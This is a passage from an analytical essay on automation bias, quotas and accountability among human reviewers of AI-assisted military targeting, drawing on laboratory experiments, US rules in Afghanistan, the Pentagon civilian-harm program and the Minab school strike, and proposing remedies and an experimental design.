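The patent examiners and the Colombian soldiers took no advice from machines, so those studies can't show how much automation bias adds to the effects of hurry and bad incentives. Researchers can measure this in laboratory experiments by giving people a faulty machine without the pressure of a quota, a commander or a war.

### A faulty cockpit aid

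The best evidence for the psychological explanation comes from an experiment in a simulated cockpit, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

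| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events when the aid stayed silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by glancing at the gauges or map, and only one student followed none. Nobody had given them a quota or punished them for ignoring the aid. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, overstates the result by describing such students as almost always following wrong instructions.

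The students also underestimated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, but their average guess was 81 percent. People can therefore underrate a machine and still rely on it too much. This weakens one argument about Gaza, that officers could not have had much automation bias because they knew that one in ten people on Lavender's list was there by mistake. A reviewer can know that a list contains errors and still not check for one in a particular file.

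Skitka distinguishes two ways people come to follow a wrong instruction. They may never look at the other information, or they may look at it and discount it. More time could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

The experiment involved some tempo pressure. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a slow student missed the event, and the joystick task never stopped. The students without the aid had the same tasks and missed almost none of the six critical events, so the workload alone cannot explain the errors made by students with the aid. The workload may have encouraged those students to rely on the aid, but the experiment had no slower version of the task for comparison.

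The aid also improved the students' overall scores, which supports the IDF's argument that software can make analysts more accurate. But every event in the cockpit task counted the same. A targeting cell could get more decisions right and still do more harm if the errors it stopped noticing were the ones that killed civilians.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested future officers on a task closer to targeting. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet had ten rounds, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The cadet gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change the answer.

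The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst. The cadets read either that this source had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random. In a ninth condition, the cadets got no advice and could not change their answer.

The comparison group came from an earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. It found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. From that sample, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft.

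| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures are more useful because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and automation bias was therefore impossible. They also control for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

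The third row is meant to measure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. They kept their first answer in 229 of those, or almost nine out of ten. In most of these rounds their first answer was probably already right, so the row probably doesn't measure aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell distrust from confidence in one's first answer, so their finding that distrust was far more common than automation bias is doubtful.

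The public's practice score of 52 percent is also a problem for the comparison, because guessing between two answers would produce about the same score. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so part of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The gap between the groups did remain after an adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it, but stress that they can't prove this. In the adjusted comparison, people who knew more about AI were not measurably less prone to the error. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

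Although the source of the advice mattered in the full 2024 sample, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst made no statistically significant difference to either group. This counts against a special trust in machines. The cadets may simply have been deferring to a second opinion, as reviewers did with the CIA officer's estimate in the Belgrade case.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source had undergone extensive testing. In a targeting cell, the institution writes the description of a tool's testing. A headquarters that tells its reviewers a tool has proven reliable can therefore expect them to challenge it less, whether or not the claim is true.

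### What a shorter deadline might do

Kahn and colleagues used two time limits, but they combined them with images that hid more or less of the aircraft, and they did not report the effect of time separately. The Academy study therefore can't show whether people accept more wrong advice when they have less time.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades or on places where they expected the AI to be weak. The workshops were meant to help design better software, and the researchers did not vary the time limit or measure how many errors people caught. But the results suggest that some people respond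 to a shortage of time by checking selectively instead of accepting everything.

A deadline could also make people ignore a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected its output. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the plane's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out by comparing readings during combat, and they thought the climbing plane was descending. On her account, the data were correct but the crew did not have enough time to use them.

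In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to Cummings, the system fired unless its operators vetoed the computer's choice within ten seconds, and the operators lacked training.

The effect of a deadline probably depends on which response takes less effort, as with the patent examiners and Cigna's doctors. In the Academy experiment, a hurried cadet could keep her first answer, so a shorter limit might even have reduced automation bias. A hurried Patriot operator would let the machine's choice stand. A targeting officer whose screen offers an "accept" button and a form for objections is more like the Patriot operator than the cadet.

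### Making people answer for their decisions

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which they varied what participants in a computerized flight task were accountable for. Some participants knew that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the machine had failed to announce and followed fewer wrong instructions. Cummings adds that accountability also improved their performance on the task as a whole.

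This is the most important experiment for the institutional explanation, because the researchers changed an individual bias by changing a rule. Automation bias can be a real weakness in the reviewer and still depend on what her superiors ask her about afterward. In the incentive model, accountability raises the chance that someone traces an error to the reviewer. The participants risked only an awkward conversation, so the penalty for being found out may not have to be large.

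The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. A targeting cell that counts approved targets holds its staff accountable for output instead of accuracy. An officer who has to explain every morning why the list is short has a reason to trust the software more.

In a second experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance, so accountability apparently mattered most when the aid was less reliable.

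Professional pilots responded differently. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. Pilots may already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Or careful pilots may both feel responsible and check more, in which case the feeling did not cause the checking. Either way, a commander is unlikely to achieve much by merely telling experienced officers that they are accountable.

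Lerner (2003) reviews the research and concludes that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the audience they will face. Neither condition is likely to hold in a targeting cell under a quota. An investigation usually begins after a bad strike, and the staff know that their commander wants more targets. They could easily look for reasons he will accept instead of looking for errors.

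Cummings argues that software can itself weaken accountability by creating a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the harm they do. She suggests that people may treat a computer as another member of the group and pass some of the responsibility to it. She expects accountability in complex systems to come mostly from the structure of the organization and the policies of senior managers. Her article is an argument about design and does not test these claims, but like the institutional explanation, it leaves the remedy to the people who run the organization.

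### Why a targeting cell may differ

The cadets could earn 0.1 percent of the points in a course by taking part, and the median cadet finished in 12 minutes. A wrong answer could not hurt their careers or kill anyone. For real reviewers, concern for their careers would probably make them more willing to approve a doubtful target under pressure, while the risk of killing someone would make them less willing. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

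The earlier accountability experiments involved no commander, but Wilkins points out that the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure. He therefore ran a computer game with 40 participants and no such figure. Half expected an interview afterward, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with an automated partner and got different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, his measure of accountability. He also notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, which matters a great deal for officers who work dozens of shifts.

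The experiments also differed widely in how often the machine was wrong. The Academy's AI erred about half the time, while Skitka's cockpit aid gave a wrong instruction on six events in 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Skitka's students did follow a far larger share of the wrong advice than the Academy's cadets, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. If the pattern holds in targeting, the Academy figures may understate how often officers would accept an error from software that is nearly always right.

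In both experiments, participants could find the right answer on the screen. The gauges were always accurate, and the easier aircraft matched a guide. A wartime reviewer may have only a four-year-old photograph, in which case neither more time nor less trust in machines would help her find an error.

### Rivals or stages

Automation bias can occur without a quota, as it did among the students in the cockpit experiment, and the accountability experiments suggest that institutions can reduce it. Evidence for automation bias is therefore not necessarily evidence against quotas and tempo pressure as causes of nominal approval, or vice versa. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita likewise examine users, technical design and organizations together in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

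Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes how time shortages, productivity targets and approval by superiors make it rational to accept the machine's suggestions, and how people who do so for long enough become worse at noticing errors. Like the shortcuts in the accident studies, this habit could outlast the quota that started it, because automation bias would sustain it.

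This is plausible, and it fits B.'s account of officers who checked Lavender at first but later came to rely on it. But it comes from a commentary, and none of the sessions described here lasted long enough to test it. For now, it seems best to treat bias and pressure as causes that usually work together, without assuming that pressure comes first. They are competing explanations only when the question is whether a particular reviewer would have caught a particular error without a quota.

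### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could answer that question by varying the quota, the accuracy of the machine and the penalty for holding a target independently of each other. Suppose that 240 people with training in targeting review invented target folders in three-hour sessions. Each session has 60 folders with a recommendation to strike, and a full check takes six minutes and always reveals an error. Two levels of each factor give eight groups of 30 people:

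- The quota is 15 or 40 approvals per session. Nobody can honestly meet the higher one, since 40 full checks would take four hours.
- The machine is right about 80 or 95 percent of the targets, so 12 or 3 of the 60 are wrong. The participants know the rate.
- Holding a target is free, or it costs 50 cents and requires a written explanation.

Every participant earns the same bonus for meeting the quota and nothing for exceeding it. An auditor examines one in ten approvals, and a participant loses $20 for each audited approval that was wrong. Leaving aside the quota and her conscience, a participant who pays 50 cents to hold a target should hold it if she thinks it has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong, because at 25 percent the expected penalty for approving it is also 50 cents (0.25 × 0.1 × $20).

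Half the recommendations would be attributed to a named software system and half to a named analyst, with the same error rate in each half. The computer would record whether participants opened the evidence. For a random selection of folders, participants would also state how likely the target was to be wrong before they decided. Their answers would help separate people who approve against their own judgment from people who sincerely see no problem. The question would not appear on every folder because that might make participants more careful than usual.

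If *P* is the chance that a participant approves a wrong target, the results would fit a model such as

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*Q* + *b*₂*A* + *b*₃*H* + *b*₄*QA* + *b*₅*QH* + *b*₆*AH* + *b*₇*QAH*.

*Q* is 1 under the higher quota, *A* is 1 with the more accurate machine, *H* is 1 when there is a penalty for holding, and each is otherwise 0. A large *b*₁ would mean that the quota leads to wrong approvals even with the less accurate machine and no penalty for holding. If *b*₄ is also positive, the quota increases wrong approvals more when the machine is more accurate, as one would expect if hurried people rely most on software with a good record. A positive *b*₅ would mean that the quota and the penalty together increase wrong approvals more than their separate effects suggest.

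To find out whether behavior under pressure becomes a habit, the researchers would bring the same people back for ten sessions and remove the quota and penalty after the seventh.

| What to look at | Pressure alone | Automation bias alone | Pressure that becomes habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking with the low quota and free holding | Thorough | Poor, despite enough time | Thorough |
| Effect of a higher quota or penalty | Large | Small | Large |
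| Software compared with an analyst | No difference | More wrong approvals for software | Little difference at first, more later |
| After the quota and penalty end | Checking recovers | Little change | Checking stays poor |

Such an experiment would need many trials because errors are rare. Over the first seven sessions, a group with the more accurate machine would see at most 630 wrong targets, compared with 2,520 for a group with the less accurate one. Even 630 would be far more than the 20 errors behind the Academy study's estimate for the cadets.

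Monetary rewards are a poor substitute for career incentives, so an armed force could get a more realistic result by running the experiment as an exercise, with the participants' own commander announcing the quota. The experiment would not test the policy explanation, because the researchers would set the rules. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study procedures that require people to trust an algorithm too much. Some participants could play the headquarters, see the error rate after each session and be allowed to change the quota. If they left it at 40 after learning how many wrong targets their reviewers had approved, they would have knowingly accepted a weak check.

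## What changes in rules, staffing and review have done

If quotas, deadlines and penalties cause nominal approval, removing them should make reviewers check more carefully. The closest thing to a military test comes from the United States. It tightened its rules on strikes in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, and later built and then largely dismantled a program to prevent civilian harm. It has also added checks since the strike on the school in Minab.

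### Stricter rules in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that allowed troops to bomb or shell houses only under narrow conditions. He feared that civilian deaths would turn Afghans against his forces and lose the war. Troops could still defend themselves when they had no other option. His successor, General David Petraeus, revised the directive in August 2010 to require the commander approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. If the commander could not tell, he had to refuse the strike, with two exceptions concerning danger to troops.

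Petraeus thus put the burden of proof on those who wanted to strike, the reverse of what NASA did before the Challenger launch. The table gives the civilian deaths recorded in the annual reports of the United Nations mission in Afghanistan.

| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by international and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, from airstrikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
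| Caused by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |

Civilian deaths from airstrikes fell by 69 percent between 2008 and 2010, although the war was getting worse. According to US Air Force figures, aircraft released about as many bombs and missiles in 2010 as in 2008, roughly 5,000 each year, with a dip in between. Airstrikes therefore killed about 11 civilians per hundred weapons in 2008 and about 3 in 2010.

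Other changes accompanied the directives. An earlier commander had tightened the rules in late 2008, after an airstrike killed dozens of civilians in Azizabad. The American force roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, which gave commanders more people on the ground to check a house before anyone bombed it. Headquarters also began tracking civilian casualties more closely, and surveillance improved. The annual totals cannot separate the effects of these changes, but most of the changes were institutional decisions, so the totals are better evidence that institutions can reduce harm than that any one rule did. The totals also don't show whether officers checked each target more thoroughly or just refused more of the doubtful ones.

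Larry Lewis, who helped lead a 2010 military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, later concluded that forces had reduced these casualties without any apparent harm to their missions or to the safety of troops. Many soldiers disagreed. American deaths rose from about 155 in 2008 to almost 500 in 2010, but so did the number of Americans serving there, and roadside bombs caused more than half of the deaths. Lewis's conclusion is also limited, because the data would not include strikes that troops wanted but never requested.

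The critics' strongest example is the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009. Insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers, and officers at a nearby base refused repeated calls for artillery. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Military investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership in the command post, and the directive allowed fire in self-defense. Still, an officer who expects trouble for killing civilians may refuse fire that the rules permit. Petraeus seems to have recognized this problem, since his version barred subordinates from adding restrictions without his approval.

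Other officers evaded the rules. Four days before Ganjgal, a German colonel near Kunduz asked American aircraft to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers. He told the crews that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although he had no troops nearby, and the bombs killed dozens of civilians. The secret American cell in Syria later abused self-defense claims in a similar way. A strict rule with a fast exception works only if someone examines how officers use the exception.

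### The civilian-harm program

In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian harm. In 2022, after damaging press reports about strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, as Just Security recounts. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions for the Pentagon to finish by the end of September 2025.

One of the plan's objectives, to reduce mistaken identification of targets and the biases that lead to it, dealt directly with nominal approval. The main tool was the red team, a group independent of the planners that looks for reasons a plan might be wrong. A red team might have asked how the CIA officer had located the building in Belgrade, or when anyone had last looked at the Minab site. The Army reopened a school for red teams and held the first course in 2023. The plan also created a database of civilian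 harm and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands.

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that none of the 11 objectives had been fully met. Most were "mostly complete" by February 2025 (seven according to the body of the report, six according to an appendix). That label was generous, because it applied to an action once more than half of the responsible offices had finished it or were on course to finish.

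Some of the trouble came from the program itself. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not say which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, the start of the final year. It has not met since then.

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed cutting the program back or abolishing much of it. As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on either proposal, but the offices behaved as if he had:

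- The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors.
- One regional or functional command had shed most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.
- An official at another command did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change.

The protection center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Defense officials said the nine were not allowed to investigate the Minab strike.

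The lack of a signed decision does not rule out the policy explanation, because the offices could guess what their leaders wanted and did not need an order to weaken the checks. In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) attribute the outcome to Hegseth personally and say the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

Pentagon leaders describe the changes differently. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganization, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The policy office told the Inspector General that the center still had a full-time staff and so complied with the law. But the center's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported.

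It is hard to say whether the program saved anyone. The Pentagon counted 2 civilians killed by its operations in 2024 and 153 in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). But 2025 included an intense air campaign in Yemen, and deaths would probably have risen even with a full staff. In 2024 Congress's audit office recommended that the Pentagon set goals for measuring the plan's effect, but the Pentagon refused. The program is therefore a poor test of the institutional explanation, because it lost its staff before it was complete and nobody had arranged to measure whether it worked.

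The plan required the Joint Staff to standardize the words staff use to express certainty, so that "probable" would mean the same to an analyst and a commander. The DoD Inspector General doubted that the Joint Staff's work would meet the plan's intent. On February 17, 2026, eleven days before the Minab strike, the Inspector General issued a classified advisory urging the Pentagon to standardize its targeting terminology and adopt other best practices.

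### New checks after Minab

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The command also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources.

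The best argument for a machine check is that it can run on every target, including those that nobody doubts. Under the old practice, people reviewed targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and sent anything odd for a computer comparison of satellite images, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The comparison was therefore run only if somebody was already suspicious. At Minab, a simple internet search could have found the school. A program that searches public maps and websites for every address would also bring in evidence from outside the military's database, something the extra reviewers in the Belgrade case never did.

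An invented example shows how much time this could save. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 correct ones. Staff then have 114 targets to check. At 40 minutes each, that is 76 hours of work, which would take seven people one twelve-hour shift. Checking all 1,000 in the same shift would take 56 people. If staff check the flagged targets properly, only the four wrong ones that the software missed will remain.

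But about six in seven of the flags are false alarms. Staff who are behind schedule will soon notice this and may start to dismiss the flags. If they dismiss them all, the 20 wrong targets stay on the list, each with a record that the software reviewed it. Staff may also stop looking at the other 886. This would do little harm if the software misses few errors, but nobody has published how many it misses.

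In the Minab case, CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the database notices to save time. If they did, a better warning would not have removed their reason to dismiss it. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that targeting platforms of this kind could already flag old data and that the failure to set them up properly was preventable. If that is right, the process lacked someone with the time and authority to act on a flag.

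The new check also has technical limits, because Maven cannot correct the military's official databases and a stale entry may stay there until a person changes it. Public sources can also be wrong. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous account that misidentified a quarry in Yemen as an underground Houthi base. Days later a strike, allegedly American, killed eight people there. Central Command denied relying on the posts, but the case still suggests being quicker to use public sources to question a target than to confirm one.

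The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise, a similar AI tool for the staff who protect civilians cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings of an operation by 97 percent. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. The analyst could use the time saved to check it or to produce 32 more, depending on what her superiors ask for. The article gives no figure for the tool's accuracy.

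### A doctrine that expects more speed

In April 2026, about two months after the strike, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without releasing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and The Straits Times published its account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". It envisions a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that future wars may require fully autonomous systems.

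Replacing approval of each target with human monitoring would matter a great deal for nominal approval. A reviewer who has to approve each target must act before a strike can go ahead, whereas a monitor must act to stop it. If the monitor is busy, unsure or looking at another screen, the strike goes ahead. The Patriot operators in Iraq were in the monitor's position. Petraeus's directive had made refusal the default when there was doubt, but under human monitoring the default could easily be a strike.

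The chapter describes a possible future, and doctrine usually changes slowly, so the chapter may have no connection to the Iran war. The document also contains new material on reducing civilian harm. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and notes that AI could check whether data from several sources agree. This advice is sensible, but Bloomberg's account mentions no minimum review time or number of staff to go with the faster tempo. In June the Pentagon announced tools to "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options". Officers who read both the warning and the announcement will probably judge which matters more by what their commanders measure.

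### What each remedy would change

A daily cap on the number of targets per reviewer would protect the time for each check. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, a reviewer can do 15 in a ten-hour day, so a headquarters that wants 1,000 targets a day would need to find 67 reviewers or accept fewer targets. Without a cap, ten reviewers could approve all 1,000 by spending six minutes on each, and the headquarters might never notice that the checks were too short. The cap could fail if commanders assigned untrained staff as reviewers or counted several buildings as one target. It also wouldn't help if the only available photograph of a target were four years old.

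Letting reviewers hold a target without penalty would change the incentive instead. In the earlier example, a 5-point penalty for holding led the reviewer to approve any target with less than a 50 percent chance of being wrong. If the penalty were 1 point, that limit would fall to 10 percent. With no penalty, she would hold every target she had any doubt about, and the cell's work would stall. A small requirement may therefore be useful, such as having to write down what evidence would settle the matter. A hold could also expire after a set time unless a senior officer renewed it. For a fixed site, however, it would be safer to keep the hold in place unless a named commander overrode it in writing, which would make an error easier to trace to him.

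Reviewers could also work outside the chain of command that headquarters judges by its output. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that is hard to measure. The American red teams were an attempt at this, but the Army could end their training by cutting its funding, which suggests that formal independence is not enough. Independent staff also need access. A defense official told The Intercept that the protection center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen. Outside reviewers would need protected funding, a guaranteed place in the process and the power to put a target on hold.

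If headquarters counted rejected targets as well as strikes, a careful cell would no longer look idle. But a count of rejections is as easy to manipulate as a count of approvals, because staff could nominate hopeless candidates just to reject them. Headquarters could get a better measure by copying airport security, which inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans its staff check. Each month, an inspector could slip 50 folders with known errors into a cell's work and remove any that the cell approved. Headquarters would have to be certain that no test folder could reach a pilot. If the reviewers caught 40, their detection rate would be about 80 percent, give or take 11 points. Headquarters could then compare the rate in busy and quiet months.

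These remedies all apply to the reviewer or the cell. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes one that would affect headquarters. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to the software involved being suspended from similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Leaders who pushed for volume would risk losing the tool that delivered it. The idea comes from software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed number of failures fixes them before releasing new features.

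Such a rule gives the military a reason not to find the evidence. In May the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Someone outside the command would have to decide when the evidence was credible. The rule would also need to slow the strikes, because if it suspended only the software, staff might have to produce the same number of targets by hand.

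### When delay kills

Each of these remedies takes time or people, and the strongest objection to them is that delay also gets people killed. A missile launcher that escapes today may destroy a barracks tomorrow. Troops in an ambush can't wait for a red team to review a strike. An enemy that strikes faster may win, and if it cares less about civilians, more civilians could die in the end. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, argues for stronger oversight but accepts part of this objection. It describes the case for matching an adversary's pace as "not necessarily wrong" but "incomplete".

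Delaying a strike can do great harm if the target is a launcher, but often does almost none if it is a fixed building. A rule could exempt targets that pose an immediate threat, as both Afghan directives did, and require a full check of everything else. The Kunduz strike shows that inspectors would have to audit the exemptions.

Strikes on the wrong target also harm the attacker. The Joint Staff and several commands told the Inspector General that misidentification wastes munitions, ties up staff and helps the enemy's propaganda. A 2010 study of Afghanistan by Condra and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research found that an average incident in which international forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six more insurgent attacks in the district over the next six weeks. This effect is specific to wars fought among the population and would be smaller or absent in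 a short missile campaign against a distant state.

A fast campaign can still allow time to check each target if there are enough reviewers. War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision, but this assumes that one person makes every decision in turn. With 50 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target would get 72 minutes at the same tempo. That takes about 100 people on twelve-hour shifts, a small number for a force that can launch 1,000 strikes a day. The top commander would still have to rely on their work.

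Trained reviewers are scarce, however, and a command can't train more in the week before a war. If it enters the war without enough of them, it has to choose between speed and care, and some targets will be urgent enough to justify a poor check. The command's leaders should know that they are making this choice, and it would help to record it.

The same article suggests using AI as a permanent red team that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could reduce the time and effort checking takes, so both sides of the argument have reason to want it. The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that software can narrow a commander's options before he sees them. An AI red team that runs on the same data as the system it tests would also share that system's errors.

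### Who answers for a nominal approval

A quota may explain why an officer signed without checking, but it does not automatically excuse her. People excuse someone who could not have acted otherwise, or who could have done so only by accepting a hardship that nobody could fairly ask her to bear. A soldier whose commander threatens to shoot him may have such an excuse, but an officer who risks a late promotion does not when signing without checking may lead to the deaths of a family.

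Her best defense is that she couldn't check. If she had only six minutes and an old photograph, she couldn't have discovered the shop however conscientious she was. But she could still have declined to certify the site as a weapons store, or written "not verified" on the folder. She is most to blame if she knew that her signature would mislead the next person who relied on it. An officer who learned the shortcut from colleagues and sincerely thought it was a proper check is less to blame, though she may be at fault for never questioning it.

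The laws of war require attackers to verify a target and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. A serious violation is a war crime when someone commits it deliberately or recklessly, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The organization's Washington director said that the Minab strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a commander who overrides a notice about old data to save time is more exposed to a charge of recklessness than an analyst who never saw the notice.

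Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision on the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but the last person to decide is not always the one who could most easily have prevented the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI system misidentified the school treats the machine as a separate source of error instead of one part of a larger targeting system.

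The new American doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever software they use. This provides a basis for holding a commander responsible for a deadline that his staff cannot meet without cutting their checks short, because setting the deadline is a decision about timing.

Holding such a commander criminally liable is harder. Under the rules on command responsibility, a superior can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing. But if a dozen people each made a small, honest mistake, there may be no crime by a subordinate. The commander might still have broken the duty to verify, which planners share. A state can also owe compensation even if no one committed a crime.

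Blaming headquarters need not let the reviewer off or give her even less reason to check. It would do so only if blame were a fixed amount to be divided between them, and two people who carry out a robbery together are each guilty of the whole robbery. A tribunal could treat the quota as a reason to punish the reviewer less severely and the person who set it more severely, while still finding both at fault.

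An inquiry applying this would need to know how the officer responded to the pressure. If she had held three targets that week and her superior had released them all, he would bear most of the blame for the fourth. Her claim that she had no choice would be much harder to believe if she had never held a target and nobody had ever stopped her from holding one.
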